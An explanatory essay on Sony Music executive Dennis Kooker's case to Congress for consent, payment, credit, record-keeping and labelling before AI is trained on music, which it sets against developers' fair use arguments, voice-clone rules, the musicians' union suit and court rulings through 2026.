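# Dennis Kooker on consent and licensing before AI is trained on music

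## Who Dennis Kooker is and what he asked Congress for

Dennis Kooker is President of Global Digital Business at Sony Music Entertainment, the recorded-music arm of the Sony group and one of the three largest record companies. His team negotiates the contracts that let Spotify, YouTube Music, Apple Music and other services use Sony's recordings. Since November 2023 he has argued publicly that companies building generative AI (software that produces new text, images or audio on request) should get permission and pay for it through the same kind of contract before they train a system on music. Several of the largest AI developers disagree and say US copyright law already lets them train without permission.

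### A seller of licences

Kooker worked in accounting before he moved into licensing. In *Testimony of Dennis Kooker*, given to the US Copyright Royalty Judges in 2014, he lists a business degree, an MBA, various jobs at the music company BMG, and three years as controller of Sony BMG, Sony Music's predecessor. He moved to the digital and sales division in 2007. Skates (2012), in *Sony Names New Top Digital Exec*, reported his promotion to president of the division in January 2012. He still held the post in March 2026, when Music Week's *IFPI Global Music Report* (2026) quoted him under that title. His predecessor as president, Thomas Hesse, later co-founded Klay, an AI music company that took a licence from Sony in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform*.

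Kooker (2023) gives the fullest account of his views in *Statement of Dennis Kooker*, a paper he wrote for a Senate forum. He reported that Sony had close to 300 active licences for its catalogue, made about 600 new agreements a year, and had around 100 negotiations open at any moment. He described the main aim of his job as licensing more services and more kinds of service.

That makes him a good witness on how music licensing works. He was there when Spotify proposed giving music away to attract subscribers. Sony's whole business was then selling discs and downloads, but his side found a way to license the free service. The same job gives him a stake in the answer. If a court or Congress decided that training on music needs no permission, an AI company might still want a deal with Sony for new releases or an artist's cooperation, but it could train without one, so Sony's price would fall.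 Kooker is therefore an interested party on what the law requires, and his degrees are in business. He also writes mostly as "we" and sets out principles that Sony had adopted, so the statement is company policy in his words.

### Two copyrights, and what training copies

A music track has two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and words) and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the recorded performance and often belongs to the record label rather than the performer. Anyone who wants to use the track generally needs permission for both. Klay, for example, signed one deal with Sony Music Entertainment, Kooker's company, for recordings and another with Sony Music Publishing for songs. It also signed separately with the recording and publishing arms of Universal and Warner.

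US copyright in a recording covers only copying of its actual sounds. Other musicians may perform the song again and imitate the original as closely as they can, though they still need rights in the composition. In *Comments of the American Association of Independent Music and Recording Industry Association*, sent to the Copyright Office in October 2023, the US record labels' trade bodies argued that this freedom to imitate does not extend to AI, because a model makes no fresh performance and depends on the recordings it was trained on. If that argument fails, an AI-generated track that only sounds like a Sony record may not infringe Sony's recording copyright, and Sony's strongest complaint is about the copying done during training.

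That copying is hard to avoid. To build a music generator, a developer collects many recordings and stores the files on its own computers. Software converts each file into numbers and runs the model on them, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal values slightly so that its predictions come closer to the real audio. After enough rounds, the model can produce new audio from a written prompt. The finished model need not hold the files in any recognisable form, but the developer has made copies to build it, and copying is one of the acts that copyright reserves to the rights holder.

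AI developers largely accept that they copy works, but argue about whether the law allows it. In the United States, their defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts apply it case by case, weighing four factors. Some other countries have a text and data mining exception, which lets people use computers to copy works for analysis without a licence. In some of those countries, owners can opt out.

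### The forum of 29 November 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023 with Senators Rounds, Heinrich and Young. Their Senate AI Working Group listed the one Kooker attended as the seventh, on transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. The forum was held behind closed doors, but the organisers posted every participant's statement, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Senate AI Forum Focuses on Intellectual Property Issues*. Axios' *Next Senate AI forum will focus on IP and copyright* (2023) listed other speakers, including the musician Rick Beato, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, and Ben Brooks of the AI developer Stability AI.

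Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, divided the copyright problem into input (the use of protected works to train a system) and output (the uncertain legal status of what the system produces). He wanted to protect creators, but warned that forcing AI companies to reveal too much of their intellectual property could stifle innovation.

### The "distorted view" he was answering

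Kooker told the senators that "the technology industry and speculative financial investors" had put forward "a very distorted view of copyright" in recent filings to the U.S. Copyright Office. The filings were responses to the Office's public inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), which opened on 30 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023), the Office received more than 9,700 comments, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Stability AI all argued that training without permission is fair use.

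Kooker named no filing. He attributed a whole bundle of positions to the other side:

- that training on music is fair use, so that companies may take "the entire value produced by the creative sector" without permission or payment
- that artists should have only very limited rights in their names and likenesses
- that consumers, and not the AI platforms, should be liable for what the platforms generate
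- that keeping records of training data is impossible or too burdensome
- that enforcing copyright stifles innovation

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, fits his phrase "speculative financial investors." Its *Comments of a16z* (2023) match his description of such investors' arguments on fair use and innovation. The firm argued that training extracts facts and statistical patterns, which nobody can own, and that courts had already excused wholesale copying for search engines and for Google's book search. It said that exposing developers to copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" their models. It also considered licensing unworkable, because a model may need billions of items whose owners nobody can trace, and any meaningful payment would run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which only the largest technology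 companies could afford.

The match ends there, as Andreessen Horowitz did not discuss likeness rights, liability for outputs or record-keeping, and said little about music. The firm's filing describes musicians as users of AI tools, and its licensing argument relies on the examples of blog posts, social media threads and customer reviews. Those are much harder to license than a record catalogue with a known owner, so the firm's claim that licensing is impossible is weaker for music than for text.

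Kooker's remark about consumers has some basis in other filings. The technology trade group TechNet (2023) objected to "the inefficiency of imposing liability on the developers" of tools with many legitimate uses. If the developer is not liable for an infringing song, the most likely remaining defendant is the person who typed the prompt, though Kooker put this more harshly than TechNet did.

Kooker's phrase about taking the creative sector's "entire value" is his own judgement of the effect of the developers' position, not something they proposed. They denied taking protected expression at all. Anthropic, which Universal had sued the month before over song lyrics, said that it copied only for "performing a statistical analysis of the data", as quoted in Radio X's *Facing UMG Lawsuit, Anthropic Tells Copyright Office* (2023). Kooker therefore reported the central claim accurately but combined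 several parties' arguments, and his own judgement of them, into a single view. The central claim also divided the AI industry. Ed Newton-Rex, an executive at Stability AI, resigned over that company's stance on fair use, as Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has issued nearly 10,000 deepfake takedowns* recounts.

### The five requests

Kooker's statement ends with five things that he wanted from Congress and the federal agencies, in this order:

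1. Consent, compensation and credit. Anyone who builds a product or business with music should have the owner's consent, and should give appropriate payment and credit. Kooker thought it essential to know why a developer is training a model, what products will come of it and how they will make money.
2. Confirmation that copying music for training is not fair use. Kooker wanted Congress to guarantee, and agencies to take as their starting point, that a developer who copies music for AI training is not "in itself" making fair use of it.
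3. Protection of voice and likeness. Nobody should clone an artist's voice or likeness without the artist's express permission, and Congress should write that into federal law.
4. Record-keeping. AI companies should keep accurate records of what they copy, with legislation to make sure that they do.
5. Labelling. Listeners should know whether a human being or a machine made the music they are hearing.

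Kooker's request for consent depends on his request about fair use. Fair use allows copying without permission, so if AI training qualifies, a developer can ignore a label's refusal and any payment is voluntary.

Kooker's request to Congress on fair use can be read in two ways. Earlier in the statement, he says that training is not fair use when its purpose is to create new musical works that compete in the music market. The request omits that condition. Read broadly, it would rule out fair use for any copying of music to train any AI model, including one that recognises songs or detects fakes. But "in itself" may only mean that training should not automatically count as fair use, and Kooker complains in the same passage about people who say it should. Under this narrower reading, courts would continue to decide case by case.

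In the trade press, Complete Music Update's *Sony Music digital chief asks Congress to close "legal loopholes"* (2023) led with another of the five, voice clones, and covered training further down. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, similarly called for protections that let creators "maintain their identities", which might include transparency about training data. He did not mention fair use, or consent and payment for training.

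### The AI he wanted

Kooker does not oppose AI in music. He told the senators that Sony was having roughly 200 active conversations with start-ups and established companies about creative and marketing tools, ways to find unauthorised uses of its artists' work, and products new to the market. Some of the talks included possible investments by Sony. He expected various elements of AI to "become routine in the creative process", and saw uses for it in data analysis and in reporting royalties to artists.

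Kooker objected to the generative products then on sale. He said streaming services were receiving about 100,000 new recordings a day, including "many" AI-generated tracks (he gave no figure), and that these tracks competed with human artists without giving listeners a new kind of product.

He contrasted these with a project that Sony was about to release, in which fans could remix an existing album and alter its artwork by typing prompts. Music Business Worldwide suggested that he meant a collaboration with The Orb and David Gilmour, built with the AI company Vermillio. The developer had trained the visual part on the album's artwork, with the artists' approval. For the sound, Kooker says only that it was "developed from excerpts of the music". The project illustrates consent well, since the artists brought the idea to Sony. It is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a general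 music generator, which needs a great many recordings by many different people. Kooker himself called the project a very expensive experiment that might not become the next business model.

### Later statements

Kooker has spoken about this several times since, including twice at London launches of the annual report from IFPI, the record industry's international trade body. His targets have changed with the news, but he still proposes the same basic bargain.

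- March 2025: In Music Week's *As IFPI reveals global market results, industry leaders address threats and opportunities* (2025), he opposed text and data mining exceptions and a wider fair use rule, and still insisted on payment, calling data "an essential cost of doing business".
- November 2025: Welcoming the Klay deal, he still put permission first: "proper licenses are needed from rightsholders".
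- March 2026: In Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*, he repeated his call for labelling and still wanted AI to grow the business, through "ethical AI partnerships" that bring artists new income.

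## Consent: whose permission, and for what

Two of Kooker's five requests are about permission. The owner of the music would have to give it for training and new products, and a singer would have to give it for a clone of her voice. Since a label often owns the recordings, a singer might be able to veto clones of her voice but have no say in whether a developer trains on her albums.

Copyright is property that performers commonly sign over in their recording contracts, and the label then decides who may copy the recordings. A singer who has signed away every recording still has a voice and a reputation, and a clone can make her appear to sing words she would never have sung. Kooker called cloning "a very personal decision for the artist" and linked it to the right "to speak or to choose not to speak".

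Payment alone is not enough for Kooker, who wants owners to be able to refuse and to know the purpose before they agree. An owner who is paid but cannot refuse has no control over what the developer builds. A label might license a tool that recognises songs but refuse, at any price, a generator that competes with its artists. A singer might turn down any sum for a clone that endorses a politician.

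Kooker was not entirely consistent about whether the owner's permission is enough. When he set out Sony's principles, he wrote that training a model to make competing music cannot happen "without consent, credit and compensation to the artists and rightsholders". That suggests the artist must agree as well as the owner, but his request to Congress mentions only the owner.

### Voice clones

US copyright in a recording does not stop imitation, so it gives a singer little protection against a voice clone. Many US states have right of publicity laws, which let people control the commercial use of their identity, but Kooker considered these inconsistent and often too weak. He complained that platforms that were slow to remove fakes cited "loopholes in the law". He thanked four senators for drafting the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness.

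On 18 June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a new version of the bill, McDermott (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. It would require platforms to take down AI deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). A few senators worried about free speech but expected to resolve this before the full Senate votes, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The bill would then still need to pass the House.

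If singers can license their voices, labels can ask for that license in a recording contract. Kooker's "express permission" would be worth much less if new artists had to give it in advance as a standard term.

Kooker's evidence that clones are a real problem is the number of takedown requests Sony has sent. By November 2023 it had sent close to 10,000, all for fakes that its artists had asked it to remove. Music Week reported more than 75,000 by March 2025 and 135,000 by March 2026. The pace rose from roughly 4,000 a month between the first two counts to 5,000 a month between the last two. The number of requests doesn't show how many fakes exist or how many the platforms removed. It also grows when Sony gets better at finding fakes, and Sony is paying other companies to help it find them.

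The figures are even weaker as evidence about training. Someone can clone a famous voice with a small model trained on one singer's vocals, without using a large music generator. And a generator trained on Sony's entire catalogue might produce songs in no recognisable artist's voice, which would add nothing to the count. Kooker called deepfakes "demand-driven" and said the worst appear while an artist is promoting new music. That demand would exist even if every AI company had a licence.

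### The Orb and David Gilmour remix

The unnamed remix project in Kooker's statement is almost certainly *Metallic Spheres In Colour*, by The Orb and David Gilmour of Pink Floyd. Sony Music's *The Orb and David Gilmour Launch 'Metallic Spheres In Colour'* (2023) describes a project with the same features. Kooker also said that the artists approached Sony, as he does in the statement, in Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music debuts generative AI music project with Pink Floyd’s David Gilmour*. The remix site opened on 21 November 2023, but Kooker's statement, dated 29 November, describes the launch as upcoming, presumably because he wrote it earlier.

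Vermillio trained its image and music models on material that Sony and the artists had supplied and approved, according to Robinson's *The Orb and David Gilmour Launch AI Remix Project*. Fans listened to part of the album and typed how it made them feel, and the image model produced a new cover in the style of the original. They then set sliders for mood and tempo, and the site combined those settings with what they had typed to make a new version of the music. At launch, fans could share 30-second clips. They could later buy and download their tracks, according to Vermillio's *Fans Want Artist-Led AI Experiences*.

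The musicians also agreed to the product itself and to the limits on what fans could do with it. Kooker told Music Business Worldwide that the team had "limited the number of parameters" open to fans, because artists did not want output that was "completely unknown". His request to Congress would guarantee musicians much less say, because if Sony owned the recordings, its consent alone would have met that request.

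Even so, the public accounts do not cover everyone involved. The image model imitated the work of Simon Ghahary, who made the cover, and neither Kooker nor Sony mentioned whether he had agreed, though a contract may have covered it. The original album grew out of a remix of Gilmour's version of a Crosby, Stills, Nash & Young song, and the producer Youth and the musician Michael Rendall worked on the new album. A single album by willing artists involved all these people, so a generator trained on a large catalogue will need someone to agree on the musicians' behalf, usually the label.

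### When the label agrees and the musician does not

Suppose a label licenses a singer's albums for training and she objects. Under the rules Kooker asked Congress for, the label's license would give the developer the consent it needs. She could stop the label only if her contract gave her the right to approve such deals. She could still veto a clone of her voice, so the developer could train on her singing but would have to stop users from generating an imitation of it.

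The big record companies seem to be heading for much the same split. They plan to ask artists to approve voice clones and songwriters to approve remixes, but apparently not to consult either before using whole catalogues for training, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026). The article describes the majors in general when discussing their deals with the music generator Udio, but Sony has no such deal.

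Many musicians may care less about whether AI developers train on their work than about being paid and credited. Participants at a closed roundtable at University College London in March 2026 said this was true of creators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Report on a roundtable on music, generative AI, and copyright* (2026). This evidence is second-hand, since the participants came from across the music business, technology, law and government. They disagreed about whether creators would be paid. Some thought most existing contracts already provided for payment, while others pointed out that many contracts promise it only for "direct and identifiable" uses, which might exclude training.

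Session musicians, who play on other people's records, are in a weaker position because they generally own no part of the recording and have no famous voice to protect. Their union in the United States and Canada, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026. Both companies had sued AI music generators for copying their recordings and then settled, Universal with Udio and Warner with Udio and Suno. In its *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), the union alleges that the labels took money for the past copying, licensed recordings for further training, and paid the session players nothing. The union has not seen the agreements and bases much of its complaint on press releases and news reports.

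Its case rests on a "new use" clause in its contract with the labels. When a label uses a recording for a purpose the contract does not cover, it must tell the union which recording, who is getting it and what for. It must also pay the players what they would have earned if they had originally made the recording for that purpose, at the rate set by the union agreement for such work. For a few uses, such as video games, the contract instead gives the players a percentage of the licensing revenue.

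Universal replied that the clause is "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. By Universal's reading, the clause applies only where another union agreement already sets a rate, and none does for AI training. Warner accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", since the two sides were already bargaining over their next contract. Universal also publicly defended its AI deals, saying they ensured payment for artists and songwriters, as Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music* reports.

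Universal has a point about the payment formula, which can't produce a figure without a rate. Its argument is less convincing on notice, because a label can name the recordings it has licensed whether or not a rate exists. In mid-September 2026 the judge was considering the labels' request to dismiss the case, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If he refuses, the labels may have to disclose their AI contracts. But the union is suing for money and information, so even if it wins, a session player will not be able to keep a recording out of a training set.

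Sony is not a defendant and has not settled with Suno or Udio, so the case is not evidence of how it treats its own musicians. Kooker told Robinson that "we want our artists to lead and guide us", but he was discussing a project that the artists had proposed. It is unclear whether Sony would ask a singer before licensing her albums for training, or let her opt out.

### Asking first or opting out

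If a developer writes to the owner of an obscure recording and never hears back, under Kooker's rule the silence counts as a refusal. The developer has to leave the recording out, even if the owner has died or would have agreed. This is a small problem with the major labels, which have departments to answer such letters. It is a bigger one with old or self-released music, where Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about untraceable owners has some merit.

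The European Union's text and data mining exception, in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, is an opt-out rule, which treats silence as agreement. Owners who want to opt out must reserve their rights, and for online material they must do so in a form that software can read. In May 2024 Sony Music Group, the parent of Kooker's company, wrote to more than 700 AI companies and streaming services, telling them not to train AI on its songs, lyrics, cover art or data without explicit permission. *Sony lays down the gauntlet on AI* (Carman and Shaw, 2024) connects the letters with the EU's encouragement of such public reservations.

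Kooker opposes text and data mining exceptions, but while one is in force, an owner who stays silent loses out. Sending the letters therefore does not mean that Sony accepts opting out as a fair system. In the United States, the letters have less effect. If training is fair use, Sony cannot forbid it by letter, and if it is not, the developers needed permission anyway. At most, a letter might help Sony show later that a company knew of its objection.

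Opting out also puts the work on the owner. Copies of a hit song are all over the internet, many uploaded by fans, and a notice on Sony's website is not attached to them. According to Wolters Kluwer, participants at the London roundtable discussed an inaudible watermark that survives most changes to a file and could carry the owner's refusal. The watermark would not protect copies already in circulation.

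Opting out after training is a bigger problem, because the developer would need to remove the music's influence from the finished model, which researchers call machine unlearning. *No Encore* (2025) tested existing unlearning methods on models that generate music from text and found that they did not work when applied directly. The models also got worse on the music they were supposed to retain. These results are preliminary, and better methods may come. For now, the only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, which is probably the best practical argument for asking first.

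A musician who consents to AI training may not be able to withdraw that consent later, and music already in a trained model stays there. Symphonic, a distributor for independent artists, invites them to license their music for AI training and passes on 80% of the net revenue. Under its standard terms, artists opt in with a whole account, not song by song, and licences already granted can outlast the artist's contract, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026).

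### Keeping records and tracing influence

An owner cannot enforce a refusal without knowing what the developer copied, which is usually hard to prove from the finished model. Kooker therefore wants the law to require records of training data, which he warned would otherwise be "lost forever". In their case against Suno, the labels first listed 560 recordings. They learned from evidence Suno had to hand over that it had used "millions" of theirs, and in May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 works, according to a court filing cited by the American Federation of Musicians. Few musicians could afford a lawsuit to find out whether a developer had used their songs.

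Kooker called it "trivially simple" for a technology company to keep such records, given the size of the models it builds. He is about right if the records are just a list of files. An entry with a title, a source, a date and a digital fingerprint might take a kilobyte, so a million recordings would need about a gigabyte, compared with several thousand gigabytes for the compressed audio. Working out who owns each file is harder, because every track has two copyrights and the developer may have taken it from a website that labelled it badly. But a developer that does not know the owner can still record what it copied and from where.

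Developers increasingly resist disclosure by claiming that their training data is a trade secret, according to Wolters Kluwer. The roundtable's participants generally expected the EU's current transparency rules to make little difference. Some suggested that courts should draw adverse inferences against a developer that refuses to disclose its data.

Kooker also wants records so that artists can be paid correctly for the new works a model produces. That requires attribution, which means working out which training recordings influenced a given output and by how much. A complete list of training files can show that a guitarist's album was in the training set, but not whether the album contributed anything to a particular song the model generated.

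The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the album and see what changed, but doing that for every recording would be too expensive, so researchers look for shortcuts. Choi and colleagues at Sony AI, a research arm of the Sony group, tried one based on unlearning. They make the model forget the song it has just generated, then check which training recordings it now predicts less well. The recordings whose predictions worsen most are presumably the ones that most influenced the song. Unlearning doesn't have to work as well here as it does for an opt-out, because it only has to rank the recordings by influence, and the researchers can discard the damaged model afterwards.

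It is hard to tell whether the ranking is right, because with an ordinary model nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. *TrueMuse* (2026), which cites the Sony AI work and describes attribution for text-to-music models as "largely unexplored", offers a first standard test. The test gives a model extra training on a known set of recordings, then checks whether an attribution method picks out that set. Researchers were still building a way to measure success three years after Kooker asked for "correct attribution".

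Kooker presented the remix project as proof that training, control and attribution can work together. But attribution is easy when a model remixes a single album, because the source is already known. It is much harder in a general music generator, and a law requiring developers to keep the records Kooker wants of their training music would not solve the problem. Developers could still use those records to pay by a simpler rule, such as an equal fee for every recording listed.

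## Why he says training is not fair use, and what developers answer

Kooker's fair use argument takes up two sentences of his Senate statement, and he cites no statute or court decision for it. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Training a model on music means copying recordings.
2. The developer makes the copies in order to create new musical works.
3. The new works compete in the music market.
4. So the copying is not fair use.

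The companies that make music generators largely concede the first two steps. Suno told a Massachusetts court in 2024 that it had trained its program on "tens of millions" of recordings. Its rival Udio (2026) admitted to using "a vast amount". The remaining disputes are how much the generated songs compete with existing ones and whether that competition makes the copying unfair.

### The four factors

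The Copyright Act gives courts four factors to weigh, and Kooker's premises bear on three of them.

- Purpose of the use: A court asks whether the copier is doing something new with the work (a "transformative" use) or using it for much the same end as the original. It also considers whether the use is commercial. Kooker's second premise belongs here, since a company that copies songs to sell songs has a purpose close to the original's.
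- Nature of the work: Copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones. Kooker doesn't argue this point, but it favours the labels.
- Amount copied: Kooker's first premise belongs here. Developers generally copy whole recordings, which counts against them, though courts have excused complete copies when the purpose required them and the public never saw them.
- Effect on the market: Kooker's third premise belongs here. Courts look at harm to the original's sales and licensing, including the harm that would follow if many others did the same.

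Judges weigh the fair use factors together, and purpose and market effect usually matter most. Competition alone does not rule out fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court let Accolade copy Sega's game code to learn how Sega's console worked, even though Accolade then sold competing games. Kooker's conclusion therefore holds only if making new songs is not transformative enough to outweigh the competition. Sony can argue that Accolade wanted technical details that copyright doesn't protect, while a music generator learns from the performances.

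Kooker asked agencies to "presume" that training on music is not fair use. This would change little in court, because fair use is a defence and developers already have to prove it. The guarantee he wanted from Congress could change much more.

### The principle and the request, tried on three products

Kooker's principle covers only training to create competing music, but his request, read broadly, covers all training on music. The difference doesn't matter for a song generator like Suno, because its training would not be fair use under either one.

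The difference between Kooker's principle and his broad request matters a great deal for a tool that recognises songs. Its developer copies recordings so that a phone can identify the song playing nearby. The tool makes no music, so it does not violate Kooker's principle, but under his broad request the developer would still need permission. Existing law probably favours the developer. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a federal appeals court let a company store whole student essays to detect plagiarism, which is a similar use. Kooker welcomed tools that find artists' music "when used in an unauthorized fashion". He could reply that Sony would gladly license recordings for such tools, and it probably would. But a university lab building one would also need permission from every other owner, including those who do not respond to requests.

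Kooker's principle is harder to apply to a chatbot trained on lyrics. Sony Music Publishing, a sister company of Kooker's, sued Anthropic with Warner Chappell in August 2026 over what they described as "tens of thousands" of compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was trained on lyrics among billions of other texts. It mostly does other work, but it will write a song on request. The principle probably doesn't cover Anthropic if Kooker's phrase "for the purpose of creating new musical works" means the developer's main purpose, but it covers almost every general chatbot if the phrase includes any foreseeable use. The broad request would cover Claude as long as "music" includes lyrics.

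The publishers' suit also goes beyond Kooker's argument. Two of its four counts concern the alleged downloading of pirated books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and could succeed even if training is fair use. Kooker's principle applies equally to a developer that buys every album and one that takes them from a pirate site.

### The developers' answer

Suno argues that a model learns facts about music that nobody owns. Its 2024 answer described these as "statistical insights", such as which sounds tend to appear in which kinds of music, how the drum beat varies between country, rock and hip-hop, and what a guitar tends to sound like in each. Suno (2026) repeated the phrase in September 2026. The company accepts that it made copies along the way, but Engadget's *AI startup argues scraping every song on the internet is 'fair use'* quotes it as calling this "part of a back-end technological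 process, invisible to the public". On this view, the copies are a means of making a new product that doesn't infringe.

Suno also says that its songs contain no samples. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno argues none of the millions of tracks made on its platform* reports that Suno made this argument against independent artists who claim that particular Suno songs copy theirs. Suno relies on section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, which allows imitation of recordings. It says an output that sounded "identical to the original" would still not infringe the recording's copyright unless it contained a piece of the original audio.

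Together these points give developers a strong reply on market effect. The law permits a covers band's licensed imitation to take sales from a Sony hit. Developers can say that competition from an AI sound-alike is no different, and that a court should not count it as harm.

The weak point in this argument is that section 114(b) is about the output. The band learned the song by listening, while Suno copied the file, and a rule that allows imitation does not necessarily allow the copying that made it possible. The section also applies only to recordings, so a generator that reproduces a melody or a verse can infringe the composition without sampling anything.

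Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, gave a more general defence to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said training is typically fair use because developers do not design generative AI to copy original expression, according to Crowell & Moring's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He urged the senators to judge fair use by how closely the output resembles the input, not by whether it could replace the input commercially.

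Sag's test is almost the reverse of Kooker's principle. A generator could take half of Sony's listeners and still be lawful under Sag's test if none of its songs resembled a Sony song. Kooker's principle would make it unlawful even if nothing it made resembled anything in its training data. Sag and Kooker disagree about whether copyright protects a song's owner only against copies or also against competition from a machine trained on the song.

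### What officials and judges have decided

The U.S. Copyright Office came close to Kooker's principle in May 2025, in a pre-publication report called *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. In its view, copying vast numbers of works to make commercial content that competes with them went beyond established fair use, especially if the developer got the works illegally. It said that training an audio model to generate new recordings serves much the same purpose as the originals, while training one to remove distortion from recordings does not. The report does not bind courts, but its reasoning supports Kooker on song generators and weakens the case for his broad request.

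The Office also accepted a theory called market dilution, while admitting that it was new. Ordinarily, a copyright owner shows market harm by pointing to something that replaces her particular work. Under market dilution, she can point to many new works of the same kind, even if none of them copies hers. Kooker's argument needs some version of this theory because he objects to AI songs that compete with human artists, whether or not they resemble any one recording.

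In June 2025, two federal judges in California split over dilution in cases about books, though both developers won on training. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) summarises. He gave no weight to competition from new works, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but rejected that comparison, because teaching children to write doesn't let millions of people produce competing books in seconds. He thought dilution could often defeat a fair use defence, and he named songs among the things AI might produce in endless amounts. Meta won because the authors suing it had hardly any evidence of dilution.

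A third California judge, Eumi Lee, is considering whether training AI on lyrics is fair use, in a suit that Universal and two other publishers brought against Anthropic in 2023. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, the publishers' lawyer told her that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for lyrics in six months. She asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics showed that it threatened demand for their songs, EconoTimes reports. She appeared open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by then, and her remarks at a hearing are a poor guide to how she will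 rule.

According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic also argued that if Claude reproduces a lyric, the person who prompted it directly infringes, not the company. Kooker had attributed much the same position to the technology industry in 2023. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November a California judge dismissed the publishers' claims in a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, but let them amend their complaint.

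In September 2026, the Third Circuit sided with the copyright owner in the only federal appeals court ruling so far on AI training and fair use. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. It trained the program on questions that its contractors had written from Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) and paired with passages from judicial opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, found that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

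Ross's customers saw only passages from the opinions, never the headnotes, so the ruling is a problem for Suno's argument that copying is fair when it happens out of sight and leads to a new product. It also supports Kooker's argument that competition makes the copying unfair. The record labels' and music publishers' trade bodies had made that argument in a brief in the case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026).

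It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to music. Before it was issued, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's program generated nothing new, used material of relatively low creativity, and competed more directly with the copyright owner than Anthropic or Meta do. The difference in creativity helps the labels. The trial judge had counted the nature of the work and the amount copied in Ross's favour, according to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training*, but a pop song has a much stronger claim to protection than a headnote. The lack of generated content in Ross's case helps Suno, which can argue that its own output is new.

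Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised the trial judge for barely explaining why this copying differed from the copying courts had allowed for plagiarism detection and book search. After the appeal, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision "a disservice to fair use". Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reached the opposite conclusion for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but Sony's cases are in Massachusetts and New York, where judges may follow the ruling but don't have to.

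### How much AI music competes

Kooker said in 2023 that 100,000 new recordings reached streaming services each day, but he didn't say how many were AI-generated. The streaming service Deezer has since reported receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, more than 34% of its deliveries, and nearly 90,000 a day by July 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. The July figure was about half of new uploads. That leaves roughly 90,000 to 100,000 other tracks a day in both periods, close to Kooker's total for 2023. The comparison is rough because he was describing streaming services in general, but AI seems to account for most of the growth since he spoke.

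Deezer (October 2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that AI tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically have bots play tracks so they can collect the royalties. If 85% of the plays were fake, genuine listening to AI tracks would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Streaming services generally pay rights holders from a common pool according to their share of streams, so an upload that nobody plays takes almost nothing from a human artist. Fraudulent streams do take money from the pool unless the service catches them. But this is an unusual form of competition, because no listener has chosen an AI song over a human one, and a court could blame the fraudster rather than the company that trained the model.

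Anthropic has found a March 2026 statement in which Universal told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue", according to PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. Universal had reason to reassure investors, and Sony did not make the statement, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the labels' claim in the Ross case that AI music is diluting royalty pools.

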